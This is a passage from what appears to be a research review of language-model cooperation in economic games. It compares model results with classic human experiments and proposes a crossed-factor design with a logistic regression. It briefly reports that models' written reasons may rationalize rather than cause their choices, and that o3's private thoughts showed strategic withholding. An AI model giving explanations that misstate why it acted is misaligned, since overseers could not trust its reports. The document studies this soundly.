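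Gemini 2.0 Flash may not have been very cooperative to begin with. It may simply prefer the option called A, which was always the cooperative choice in these two games and which it chose almost every time. It also chose Option A in all 100 runs of two other games, where that meant giving up 6 points to take 30 from someone who had behaved selfishly. In Affonso's survey, which randomized the labels and their order, the same model rarely cooperated. A preference for Option A is a less likely explanation for GPT-4o's choices, because it chose that option in only 13 percent of runs when doing so meant punishing a partner who had given it nothing.

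The dictator game results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning makes models purely self-interested. According to Li and Shirado, o1 gave nothing in 16 percent of runs. If it gave half in all the others, the average and standard deviation would be

0.84 × 50 = 42.0 and 50 × √(0.84 × 0.16) = 18.3,

which are exactly the figures they report. It seems that o1 either split the money equally or kept it all, and almost never compromised. R1 gave about 28 points fairly consistently, which is close to the human average. R1 also paid to punish a player who had taken points from someone else in all 100 runs, although a player interested only in points would never do so.

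These models still gave when their partner started with nothing, but usually kept their points in the prisoner's dilemma, where the partner already had 100 points and a gift would have doubled in value. A wish to benefit others should have led to more giving when the gift doubled. An ideal of equal shares fits the results better, because both players in the prisoner's dilemma start with the same number of points. Uncertainty about what the partner would do may also have discouraged cooperation in that game.

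Li and Shirado suggest that models learned to give spontaneously through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that reasoning techniques favor competition because they originated in games such as poker, but their experiments don't test either claim.

### Groups that can reward and punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) put seven copies of a model through 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player first chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group whose members could not. Players then contributed up to 20 tokens to the pool, which multiplied contributions by 1.6. Members of the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens to spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

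| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) | Payoff per round | Contributions over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 | high and sustained |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 | high and sustained |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 | high and sustained |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 | high and sustained |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 29.5% | 37.0 | unstable |
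| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 | fixed at a middling level |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 43.7 | fixed at a middling level |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51.4% | 43.5 | unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 39.8 | fell to zero |

All four ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama-3.3-70B did. But contributing is not clearly a sacrifice here, because it may attract rewards or prevent punishment. DeepSeek-V3 never free-rode in this game, yet it usually kept its points in Li and Shirado's one-shot games.

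Whether a model reasons also does not fully explain the difference, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked every model to justify its decisions. On average, o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, although the high setting had only one run. The group in that run earned less than if everyone had contributed nothing, which would have given each player 40 tokens. Its players punished each other nearly as often as they rewarded each other, and every punishment destroyed tokens. Players who calculated their interests well should have avoided this outcome.

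### Newer models

Results from 2026 do not show that reasoning generally reduces cooperation. When Affonso turned on thinking mode, cooperation fell from 39.8 to 39.3 percent in Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5 to 26.5 percent in Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated 36.6 percent of the time, compared with 31.0 percent for V3. The increase came from cooperating after the other player had defected, which R1 did 22.8 percent of the time and V3 did 8.8 percent of the time. After the other player had cooperated, R1 cooperated slightly less often than V3.

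Thinking raised strategic depth scores in all three of Affonso's pairs, so it did affect how the models played. However, the standard versions also wrote some visible reasoning before choosing, and that reasoning may already have produced any effect reasoning has on cooperation.

Models do not always cooperate when they answer without reasoning, either. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma when it wrote no reasoning, but Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rate in a trust game ranged from 7 to 54 percent, depending on how much of the game's history it saw.

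*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared older models with newer reasoning models in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The older models' cooperation rates ranged from 42.9 percent for GPT-4o to 56.8 percent for Claude 3.5. The newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, each cooperated 52 to 57 percent of the time.

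The newer models differed most in the last round with a generous partner, when defecting would probably have earned 7 points instead of 5. Claude always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. Reasoning evidently does not lead every model to act selfishly, even when defecting has no later consequences. But de Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, data and safety training. The newer models also had to explain every choice, while the older ones played their main runs without explanations.

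### Calculating or reciting

If reasoning leads a model to keep its points, the model can clearly play selfishly. GPT-4o kept its points after reasoning, without a selfish persona or any instruction to earn points, and the larger Llama in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's study went from full cooperation to defection when it reasoned first. Like the results with selfish personas, these results are compatible with only a weaker form of the standpoint explanation, in which a model does not usually take up the player's interest unless something in the text spells it out. A model that writes "the equilibrium is to defect" may not have taken up anyone's interest.

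De Melo and colleagues tested for recitation with a harmony game, in which cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does, as in Bin Tareaf's altered prisoner's dilemma. The older models cooperated only about 60 percent of the time. The newer models always cooperated, so they were not reciting "defect" whenever a game looked like a prisoner's dilemma. With their thinking reduced, the newer models still did better than the older ones, which suggests that training accounts for part of the improvement. The older models' mistakes also raise the possibility that some apparent generosity in the prisoner's dilemma comes from misreading the payoffs.

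Another test gives the model a reason to cooperate that the standard solution leaves out. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar their partner was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. To see why this could matter, suppose the partner makes the same choice with probability s. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating then earns more on average when

3s > s + 5(1 − s),

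or when s is above 5/7, about 71 percent. Similarity signals could induce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and greater reasoning effort brought choices closer to a formal model of similarity-based cooperation. A model that only recited the usual solution would defect at every level of similarity. So reasoning can also favor cooperation when the prompt supplies a reason for it. Each decision had only ten samples, and the effect was much weaker with more than two players.

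Evidence of calculation also comes from choices that affect nobody else. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a certain sum and a gamble, such as 5 dollars or a 10 percent chance of 100 dollars. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-4B usually took whichever was worth more on average, though nobody had told it to maximize its winnings. But the same model asked less for an object it owned than it would pay to buy it, which a self-interested trader would not do. Tak and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training may make models favor fair prices, but they did not test this.

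### What written reasons can show

A model's stated reasons may not be why it cooperated. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' justifications into categories. Groups that became more cooperative used cooperative arguments 63.4 percentage points more often than groups whose cooperation collapsed, while the collapsing groups appealed more often to the Nash equilibrium and to free-riding. This pattern would appear whether the reasons produced the choices or the models wrote reasons to suit choices they were already likely to make.

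Some of the reasons models give do not fit their behavior. Llama-3.3-70B once justified contributing all 20 tokens by saying that this would raise the project's earnings and so its own payoff. In a group of seven, each token contributed returns only 1.6 / 7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the giver. The model also mentioned possible rewards, so it may have expected to profit from those. If its stated reason is accurate, it was acting out of self-interest, although its behavior counts as cooperative.

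*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a task where agents lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 used language about withholding or bargaining in 39.3 percent of its private thoughts, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Bargaining made little sense because sharing unconditionally was the best strategy. The study concludes that such failures to cooperate were deliberate strategic choices, but concedes that the reasons models write may rationalize a choice rather than determine it. De Melo and colleagues concede the same about their models' explanations. The mismatch was plainer in Sun and Zhang's strongly steered model, whose choices sometimes contradicted its stated reasons.

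Even when reasoning drives a model's choice, it may be unclear what produced the reasoning. A model can write "defection is dominant" because it has just compared the payoffs or because that sentence often follows descriptions of such games. Researchers could learn more by editing the reasoning before the model chooses, for example by reversing one payoff comparison but keeping the conclusion. A model that relied on the comparison should change its choice more often than one that relied on the conclusion. Interventions on internal activity, such as the steering by Zhang and colleagues, also test causes directly, because they change a model's giving without relying on its explanation.

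## Tests borrowed from experiments on people

Economists had a similar dispute about people long before language models played games. In the standard public goods game, people contribute money even though they would always earn more by keeping it all. Some researchers attributed this to kindness and others to confusion about the rules, and results from the game could be explained either way. Experimenters therefore designed new versions, each of which removed a possible reason for giving.

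None of the language model results described so far comes from a full version of these experiments, although a few come from something close. The model versions below are therefore mostly proposals, and they need some adjustment because a model has no earnings. When people give money away, an economist can ask whether they understood the cost, but a model may understand the rules and still have nothing to lose by giving.

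### Payment by rank

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, had 120 economics students play ten rounds in groups of five, with new groups each round. Each player had 60 tokens per round. A token the player kept earned them one cent, and a token they contributed earned every group member half a cent. Andreoni paid 40 of the students whatever they earned in this ordinary game.

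Andreoni paid another 40 students by rank. The player with the highest earnings in the group received 95 cents for the round, and the others received 87, 80, 73 and 65 cents. Contributing still lowered a player's rank, but it could not benefit the group, because the five payments always added up to $4. The last 40 students saw their rank but received their ordinary earnings. Andreoni included them because seeing their rank might make people more competitive, or help them understand the incentives, even if it didn't affect their pay.

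| Condition | Average contribution | Players contributing anything in a round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 44.1% | 72.3% |
| Rank shown, ordinary pay | 22.8% | 56.8% |
| Paid by rank | 12.6% | 25.5% |

When students were paid by rank, Andreoni attributed their contributions to confusion. Students who saw their rank but received ordinary pay contributed more, and he attributed the difference to kindness. The remaining contributions could have come from either. On average, he classified 43 percent of decisions to contribute as kindness, 33 percent as confusion and 23 percent as unclear, so he concluded that kindness accounts for about half of cooperation.

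That conclusion depends on counting decisions instead of tokens. In tokens, Andreoni could attribute (22.8 − 12.6) / 44.1, or 23 percent, of contributions to kindness, and the cause of nearly half of all contributions remains unclear.

To adapt this test for language models, an experimenter would state in the prompt that players' final scores depend only on their rank. A model that contributes in order to raise the group's total should then stop, because the total is fixed. A model that contributes to avoid a harsh word, or because it is repeating a remembered answer, should continue.

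But payment by rank is a poor test of the helpfulness explanation, because contributing still moves other players up at the contributor's expense. Andreoni thought people were unlikely to come last deliberately to benefit others, but a model trained to put others first might do so. In Lu and colleagues' games, GPT-4o chose as if it would rather give points away than stay ahead, and Andreoni's method would classify such a model as confused.

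In his condition with rank information but ordinary pay, seeing their rank cut people's contributions by about half, with no change in how they were paid. Any experiment on models needs a similar condition, with the added wording but the old payoffs, because new rules also add words to the prompt, and models can react strongly to wording and format alone.

### Partners that gain nothing

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, used computers in place of the other people who could benefit from a participant's contributions. They put each of 32 participants in a group with three computer players, while 20 others played in ordinary groups of four. Everyone had 50 tokens in each of ten rounds, and each contributed token returned half a cent to every group member.

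The researchers fixed the computers' contributions in advance. Before each choice, participants saw how much the computers would contribute that round and read that nothing they did would change it. Contributing therefore could not help another participant or encourage anyone to contribute later.

People contributed 52.8 percent of their tokens with human partners and 28.6 percent with computers. If they were equally confused in both conditions, confusion accounts for 28.6 / 52.8, or 54 percent, of contributions with human partners. Between the first and last rounds, contributions fell from 62 to 51 percent with human partners and from 46 to 14 percent with computers. The difference, which Houser and Kurzban attribute to social motives, grew from 16 to 37 percentage points.

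Houser and Kurzban conclude that contributions declined in the ordinary game only because people became less confused. Andreoni had suggested instead that kind players became frustrated and gave up. In a comment on their study, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) withheld the information that players needed to understand the game. They found that learning in this confused state explained 41 percent of the change in contributions, which they consider a lower bound.

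Matching other players' contributions is not clear evidence of fairness. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016) found that people divide into the same types whether they play with computers or with each other, including those who match what others contribute. A model that reciprocates might also do so when its partner gains nothing from it.

In a version for models, the prompt would state that the other players are programs and that nobody receives their points. According to the helpfulness explanation, the model should stop giving, because there is no one to benefit. An ideal of fairness between people should also no longer apply. But a model that avoids the word "Defect", or that has learned "cooperate" as the right answer, should give as much as before. The standpoint explanation makes no clear prediction, since it does not specify what the model considers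 instead of its own player's interest.

This design can therefore separate helpfulness from avoidance, unlike a comparison of a base model with its assistant version. Kumar and colleagues tried a similar design when they used a random device to set repayments in a trust game, but the other player could still benefit.

The contrast between people and computers is also less clear for a model than for a person. Participants in Houser and Kurzban's ordinary game read in the instructions that their partners were people in the same room. A model only reads a description, and usually nobody receives any money in either condition. It may also treat a computer player as another agent like itself, so the prompt has to state that nobody gains. Using a fixed strategy as the opponent, as Affonso often did, does not make this clear.

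Houser and Kurzban point out that participants may have contributed tokens to save the experimenter money. A model's user is in a similar position to the experimenter, and a helpful model has been trained to consider what the user wants. The prompt should therefore also say that the user gains nothing from either choice. A model might also copy the computers' contributions, which were 93 of 150 tokens in the first round. Varying that number, including setting it to zero, would show whether the model copies it.

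### A dictator who can also take

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, changed the dictator's choices instead of the partner. Both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5. In the basic game, dictators could give up to $5. In a second version they could also take up to $1 from the other player, and in a third they could take up to $5. The final version also allowed taking up to $5, but both players had earned their money by handling mail for a charity for half an hour.

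| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Take up to $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

If people gave because they had a fixed preference about how much each player should end up with, the option to take $1 should have made little difference, because those who gave in the basic game had already chosen not to keep more money. List suggests that the new option changed the social norm. Once taking was possible, giving nothing was no longer the most selfish choice, so people could keep their money without seeming entirely selfish. When both players had earned their money, 66 percent of dictators neither gave nor took.

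The same change would be a useful test of the avoidance explanation. In the basic game, giving nothing is the harshest option. When taking is allowed, "take" sounds worse, so a model that avoids harsh choices should give less but not take anything. A self-interested model should take the full $5. A model that cares about the other player's welfare should give as much as before, because each dollar given still has the same effect on the players' payoffs. So should a model that remembers "give half" as the answer.

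The text-norm explanation fits whether or not a model gives less when it can also take money. The model may have learned that equal division is always best, or it may have learned, as people apparently have, that keeping the money is more acceptable when taking is possible. Researchers would need to measure the norm separately to interpret a drop in giving.

They would also need to rule out a preference for the middle of the range. In the basic game the middle is $2.50, which is also the gift that leaves both players with $7.50. When dictators can also take up to $5, the middle is zero, so a model that tends to choose middle numbers would seem to respond just as people do. Keeping the option to take but allowing gifts of up to $10, which is all the dictator has, would move the middle back to $2.50. If giving then rose again, the earlier drop probably came from the range of numbers and not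 from the option to take.

Another problem is that a model favoring inaction would look more restrained than List's participants. Doing nothing leaves the other player with $5, whereas the participants' median choice was to take $4.50. Researchers could instead give the model $15 as dictator and the other player nothing, then ask it how much to hand over, up to $10. The possible outcomes would be the same, but doing nothing would now be the most selfish choice.

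In the version with earned money, a model can only be told that the money was earned by sorting mail, because it has not done the work itself. If being told this made the model take less, it would be applying a learned norm about earned money.

### Measuring the norm separately from the choice

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, developed a way to measure norms and used it to explain results like List's. They assume that the value of an action a to a player is

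u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a),

where π(a) is the money it earns, V is how much the player values that money, N(a) is how socially appropriate people consider the action, from −1 to 1, and γ is how much the player cares about that.

Suppose that each dollar is worth 1 to a player and γ is 3. Keeping the money earns $2 more than sharing it, but people rate keeping at −0.5 and sharing at 0.5. The norm then gives sharing an advantage of 3 × 1 = 3, which outweighs the $2. If adding an option to take raises the rating of keeping to 0.2, that advantage falls to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and the player keeps the money because the norm has changed, even though the player's values have not.

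To measure N, Krupka and Weber described a game to respondents and asked them to rate each action from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Respondents earned money by giving the same rating as others, so they had a reason to report the shared view instead of their own. Different people then played the game.

The ratings explained most of the variation in choices across several dictator games. People were willing to give up about $5 to choose an appropriate action over an inappropriate one, an amount that was fairly constant between experiments. People rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice in every game, but their ratings of the other choices differed between games. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) later found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved people gave similar ratings.

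Researchers could have a model rate the options in some conversations and play the game in others, then estimate how much weight its choices give to points and to the ratings. If the text-norm explanation is right, the model's choices should follow the ratings when a new option or cover story changes them, in base models as well as assistants. If the model is recalling an answer, its choices should stay the same even when the ratings change. A weight near zero on points would mean the model ignores its own player's payoff, as the standpoint explanation claims.

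Sivaprasad and colleagues took a similar approach. They asked models separately for an average, an ideal and a sample value, but mostly for everyday quantities rather than choices in a game.

The main difficulty is that copies of a model, unlike different people, have the same training, so a bias toward the word "share" could affect both their ratings and their choices. Copies can also agree on a rating just because they are identical, much as the models in Bin Tareaf's naming game all picked the first name on the list. Human ratings of the same options would avoid both problems. If these ratings predicted a model's choices even with neutral labels, the model would be following a norm that people share.

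### Consequences that players can ignore

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang gave people ways to act selfishly without being certain that they had harmed anyone. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes the basic choice as either taking $6 and leaving someone else $1, or taking $5 and leaving $5. Most people chose the equal split. Selfish choices became much more common when two people made the choice and the outcome was unfair only if both acted selfishly.

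Players also became less fair when they could avoid learning how their choice would affect the other person. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but often did not. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed this in a double-blind experiment. This result suggests that some people are fair only when they cannot avoid knowing that the alternative is unfair.

A version for language models would hide the other player's payoffs and offer to show them before the model chooses. A model disposed to help should look, and then choose the equal amounts if the alternative hurts the other player. A model that only avoids harmful-sounding options has no reason to look, because taking $6 sounds harmless until the other player's payoffs are shown. If a model has no interest in the $6, as the standpoint explanation suggests, it also has no reason to avoid looking.

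Looking at the hidden payoffs would be weak evidence of concern for others, however, since assistants learn to gather relevant information before they answer. Researchers could also hide a fact that affects nobody, such as the other player's favorite color. If the model looked just as often, it was probably being thorough. They should also show the payoffs by default in some runs and let the model hide them, so that they don't mistake a tendency to accept the default for a wish to remain ignorant.

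### Confusion and indifference to payoffs

In a public goods game, a player earns the most by contributing nothing, so any mistake means contributing too much and looks like generosity. A player who chose amounts at random would contribute half of their endowment on average, which is about what people contribute in the first round.

Andreoni therefore checked his estimate of confusion with a questionnaire after the game. He described two situations and asked which choice would earn the most. Only two of the 40 students in each condition answered incorrectly. One student paid by rank answered correctly but had switched to contributing everything, to "give others a chance". The main analysis had classified this as confusion, although it was clearly kindness.

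The timing of these questions matters even more for a model. Answering them before the choice may make the model less cooperative, as other written reasoning sometimes does, while a model asked afterwards may adapt its answers to fit what it has already done. Unlike with people, researchers can instead ask a fresh copy that never plays the game.

The questions should cover what each player earns in particular cases as well as which choice earns the most, since a model could recall "defect" without working anything out. Written reasons can also reveal confusion. One of Houser and Kurzban's participants mistakenly explained, "I received a larger payoff by investing in the group exchange." Llama-3.3-70B made the same mistake when it justified contributing all its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game.

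Correct answers show that a model understands the payoffs, but not that the payoffs affect its choices. Researchers have to change the payoffs to test for this effect.

| Questions about payoffs | Choices when its own payoffs change | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Change | The model understands the payoffs and takes them into account |
| Correct | Stay the same | The model understands the payoffs but ignores them |
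| Incorrect | Change | The model uses the payoffs but cannot explain them |
| Incorrect | Stay the same | The model may be confused, indifferent or both |

The most useful change is to make contributing profitable. If each contributed token returns 1.2 tokens to the contributor, a selfish player should contribute everything, and a mistake now looks selfish. Suppose that a share q of a model's choices are coin flips, a share k are contributions whatever the payoffs, and the rest follow the model's own payoff. Its contribution rates in the ordinary game and the profitable one would be

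c₁ = k + q/2 and c₂ = 1 − q/2,

which give q = 2(1 − c₂) and k = c₁ + c₂ − 1. A model that contributed 60 percent of the time in the ordinary game and 80 percent in the profitable one would be guessing in 40 percent of its choices and contributing regardless of payoffs in another 40 percent. Only the second group needs one of the five explanations.

The older models that De Melo and colleagues tested cooperated about half the time in the prisoner's dilemma and about 60 percent of the time when cooperation was always the better choice. The same formula implies that 80 percent of these choices were guesses and only 10 percent were unconditional cooperation. The estimate of guessing is probably too high, because these were repeated games and some defections may have been retaliation. Still, a cooperation rate of 50 percent may reflect very little generosity. The formula also assumes that confused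 choices are split evenly between cooperation and defection, so researchers would have to randomize the order of the options.

A model may also be indifferent to how much its gift helps the other player. Zhang and colleagues ran versions of the dictator game in which the recipient got a quarter of the gift or four times the gift. They used these versions to check whether their steering vector still worked, but running them without steering could show whether a model gives more when giving does more good.

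Models may also have been trained on accounts of all these experiments. A model that stopped contributing when its partners were computers could be reproducing Houser and Kurzban's results, which the participants in their study could not have known. New games could avoid this problem. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) generated 883,320 of them by varying the rules of the 11–20 game, including the range of choices, the bonus and how players receive money. They had 4,500 people play a random sample of 1,500 games. Some of the games are cooperative and many have a dominant choice. Researchers could add a partner that gains nothing to some of the sampled games and compare a model's choices in the two versions. They would already have human choices for the original versions, and either version would be unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

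## A combined experiment to separate the explanations

Most of the studies described so far change one feature of a game at a time, and at least two explanations usually fit the result. An experiment that varied several features together could separate more of the explanations. The experiment proposed here uses small open-weight models because researchers can obtain some of them at each stage of training.

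### Different wordings of the same game

The experiment needs several descriptions of one game. *Same Game, Different Story* gives a definition for this. Match each option in one description with an option in the other. The descriptions are payoff-equivalent if every combination of choices then gives each player the same payoff in both:

uᵢ′(ℓ₁(a₁), ℓ₂(a₂)) = uᵢ(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two players' choices, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ translate them into the new wording, and uᵢ and uᵢ′ are player i's payoffs in the old and new descriptions. Renaming the options, reversing their order and preselecting one all satisfy the definition. If choices differ between such versions by more than chance, the change in description must have caused the difference.

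The definition still allows very different stories. *Same Game, Different Story* compares two of them, using cooperation rates read off the charts of an older study. In a prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 runs when the players were chief executives at a business meeting, but in about 99 percent of runs when they were friends looking for a compromise. Friendship can be a reason to cooperate, so the proposed experiment should keep the players strangers and vary only smaller details.

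A model can make stable choices without responding to the payoffs. GPT-3.5's choices differed least between the two stories, largely because it seldom cooperated in either. A model that always picked the first option would also be perfectly stable when the options were renamed. Half the prompts should therefore list the prosocial option first. This rules out a sixth explanation, a preference for a position in the list, which accounted for much of two models' apparent generosity in Bin Tareaf's tests. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, took a similar precaution by presenting each of 144 two-player games in four counterbalanced forms.

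Researchers should also have a program work out from the payoffs which option is prosocial, because mislabelling the options would reverse the conclusions about generosity. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 6 if both choose Option A and 2 if both choose Option B. The paper treats these numbers as payoffs but calls Option A defection, although both players would then do better if both chose it. A later study by the same team, described below, treats the numbers as penalties, which does make Option A defection.

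### The factors

The experiment crosses six factors, meaning that it tests every combination of their versions.

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Training stage | base model; after supervised fine-tuning; finished assistant |
| Action labels | approving; neutral; reversed |
| Default | none; prosocial option; selfish option |
| Payoffs | well known; newly generated |
| Question | what the model chooses; what a stranger would choose |
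| Who receives the benefit | another player; the user; nobody |

Approving labels call the prosocial option "Cooperate" and the selfish one "Defect", and reversed labels swap the two words. If a model keeps its points when "Cooperate" means keeping them, it is following the word, so helpfulness alone does not explain its choices. If it still gives its points away when this is labeled "Defect", it is not avoiding a harsh word or repeating "Cooperate" from memory. Reversed labels may confuse a model, so the neutral version is needed as a check. Two more label pairs, each combining one loaded word with a neutral one, would show whether the model favors "Cooperate" or avoids "Defect".

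Varying the default tests whether the model prefers inaction. The avoidance explanation predicts that the default will matter more when the selfish option has a harsh name, because neutral labels give the model nothing to avoid. If the default matters equally under all labels, a general preference for inaction is enough to explain its effect.

New payoffs make the model less likely to recall a particular game, provided the prompt omits the game's name and usual story. Researchers should draw the cost to the giver and the benefit to the recipient independently, because otherwise they cannot tell which affected the choice. As in the altered-payoff games described earlier, the prosocial option should sometimes pay the chooser more, so that guessing does not always look generous.

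Asking the model what a stranger would choose tests whether it overestimates how generous people are. Suppose it acts generously in 80 percent of games but predicts that only 30 percent of strangers would. A mistaken belief that everyone is generous could not then explain its choices, which would rule out the simplest version of the text-norm explanation.

The last factor builds on the experiments with partners who cannot benefit. If a model gives to those partners just as often, that rules out helpfulness and fairness. Of the five explanations, only helpfulness clearly predicts that a model will give more to the user than to another player. Another version could include the reverse case described earlier, in which the user receives the points that the model keeps.

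Comparing a model at different stages of training tests where the behavior comes from. If only the finished assistant gives, ideals learned in pretraining are not enough to explain the giving. If the base model gives as often and responds to the other factors in the same way, the behavior does not require helpfulness or refusal training. Similar rates alone would not show this, since some base models in Liu and colleagues' study cooperated regardless of the payoffs.

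### The choice model

A logistic regression can estimate how much each factor matters while the others vary. If p is the probability of the prosocial choice, the model is

log[p / (1 − p)] = α + β₁ own + β₂ other + β₃ stage + β₄ label + β₅ default + β₆ new + β₇ predict + β₈ user + β₉ nobody + β₁₀ first

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a prosocial choice, so a term on the right that adds 1 multiplies those odds by about 2.72. The constant α sets the rate of prosocial choices when every other term is zero.

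"Own" is the number of points the chooser gains by taking the prosocial option instead of the selfish one, and is usually negative. "Other" is the same difference for the recipient. When both players choose at the same time, both amounts depend on the other player's choice. Ferraz and colleagues calculated the chooser's average payoff by assuming that the other player was equally likely to choose either option. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating earns (3 + 0) / 2 = 1.5 points on average and defecting earns (5 + 1) / 2 = 3, so "own" is −1.5. The other player gets 4 points on average if the chooser cooperates and 0.5 if the chooser defects, so "other" is 3.5.

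| Coefficient | If it is positive, the model makes the prosocial choice more often when … |
|---|---|
| β₁ (own) | that choice costs the chooser less |
| β₂ (other) | it gives the recipient more |
| β₃ (stage) | the model has had more assistant training |
| β₄ (label) | the approving word names the prosocial option |
| β₅ (default) | the prosocial option is already selected |
| β₆ (new) | the payoffs are unfamiliar |
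| β₇ (predict) | the model predicts a stranger's choice instead of making its own |
| β₈ (user) | the user receives the benefit instead of another player |
| β₉ (nobody) | nobody receives the benefit |
| β₁₀ (first) | the prompt lists the prosocial option first |

The label term is 1 for approving labels, 0 for neutral ones and −1 for reversed ones, and the default term is coded the same way. With three training stages, β₃ stands for two coefficients, one for each later stage compared with the base model. When nobody receives the points, "other" is zero, so β₂ already accounts for the lost benefit and β₉ measures any remaining difference.

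The earlier prediction table gives the direction of most of these effects under each explanation. To test the standpoint explanation, the regression also needs a term that multiplies "own" by "predict". Under that explanation, a model's own points should have little effect on its choices, but a stranger's points should clearly affect its predictions about the stranger. If the chooser's points affect choices and predictions equally, the model is taking the player's interest into account, and this version of the standpoint explanation fails.

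### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that two models both make the prosocial choice 73 percent of the time in the standard game, where labels are approving and another player gains 4 points. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the chooser's cost is constant. The first model responds only to the benefit to others, as the helpfulness explanation predicts:

log-odds = −1 + 0.5 × other

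The second responds only to the labels, as the avoidance explanation predicts:

log-odds = −0.5 + 1.5 × label

In the standard game, both formulas give log-odds of 1, which is a probability of 73 percent. Three changes to the game make their predictions differ. The last column shows a third model in which each cause has half its original strength.

| Version | Helpfulness only | Avoidance only | Half of each |
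|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Reversed labels | 73% | 12% | 38% |
| Nobody benefits | 27% | 73% | 50% |
| Other player gains 8 points instead of 4 | 95% | 73% | 88% |

For example, with reversed labels the second model's log-odds are −0.5 − 1.5 = −2, a probability of 12 percent. An experiment that used only the standard game could not distinguish these models, however many answers it collected.

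### Several causes at once

Averaging the first two models gives rates of 73, 43, 50 and 84 percent, which are close to those of the model in the last column. An average over many models therefore cannot show whether each model has both causes or some models have one and some have the other. Researchers need to fit the regression to each model family separately before combining the results.

Causes can also substitute for each other. Suppose a model gives if the option has a pleasant name or if somebody benefits. It would still give if a researcher only reversed the labels, because another player would still benefit, or only removed the beneficiary, because the name would still be pleasant. A researcher who tested one change at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Giving would fall only when both changes were made together, which is the main reason to cross the factors. In the regression,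 this would appear as an interaction, a term that multiplies the two factors.

If a trigger's effect changes with training stage, the change helps show where the behavior came from. If the effect of the labels is small in base models and large in finished assistants, post-training probably strengthened the response to words. A similar increase in the effect of the recipient's gain would instead support the helpfulness explanation. Liu and colleagues found this kind of change when they gave models the same past records but different information about the future. Telling models that a shared-resource game would probably continue, instead of ending after the current round, raised restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 in fine-tuned models and 25 in aligned ones. An average over the three stages would have hidden this increase.

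Six factors form 15 pairs, and testing all of them would probably produce some false positives. The researchers should therefore choose a few pairs in advance, such as stage with label, stage with the other player's gain, label with default, and label with whether anyone benefits.

### How many games and runs

Asking one model the same question 1,000 times gives a precise estimate for that model and that question, but says little about other models or games. Ferraz and colleagues took this into account by estimating their uncertainty from resampled games instead of individual answers. In the proposed experiment, the standard error of a difference between two versions is approximately

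SE² = σ_L² / L + σ_G² / G + 2p(1 − p) / (L × G × n)

where L is the number of model families, G the number of games and n the number of answers per version of each game. σ_L and σ_G are how much the true difference varies between families and between games. More answers shrink only the last term. The formula leaves out differences that arise only when a particular family plays a particular game.

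Liu and colleagues' results provide a rough guide to σ_L. Across the seven model families, the change from fine-tuned to aligned models in one-shot games had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points in the public goods game, 14.5 in the volunteer's dilemma and 22.4 in the shared-resource game. The table is based on assumed values of 15 points for σ_L, the same for σ_G (for lack of a comparable estimate) and about 0.5 for p. The last column gives the smallest difference that the experiment would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting.

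| Families | Games | Answers per version | Standard error | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24 | 4 | 7.0 points | 23 points |
| 7 | 24 | 20 | 6.6 points | 22 points |
| 7 | 48 | 4 | 6.4 points | 21 points |
| 14 | 24 | 4 | 5.4 points | 16 points |
| 20 | 48 | 4 | 4.2 points | 12 points |

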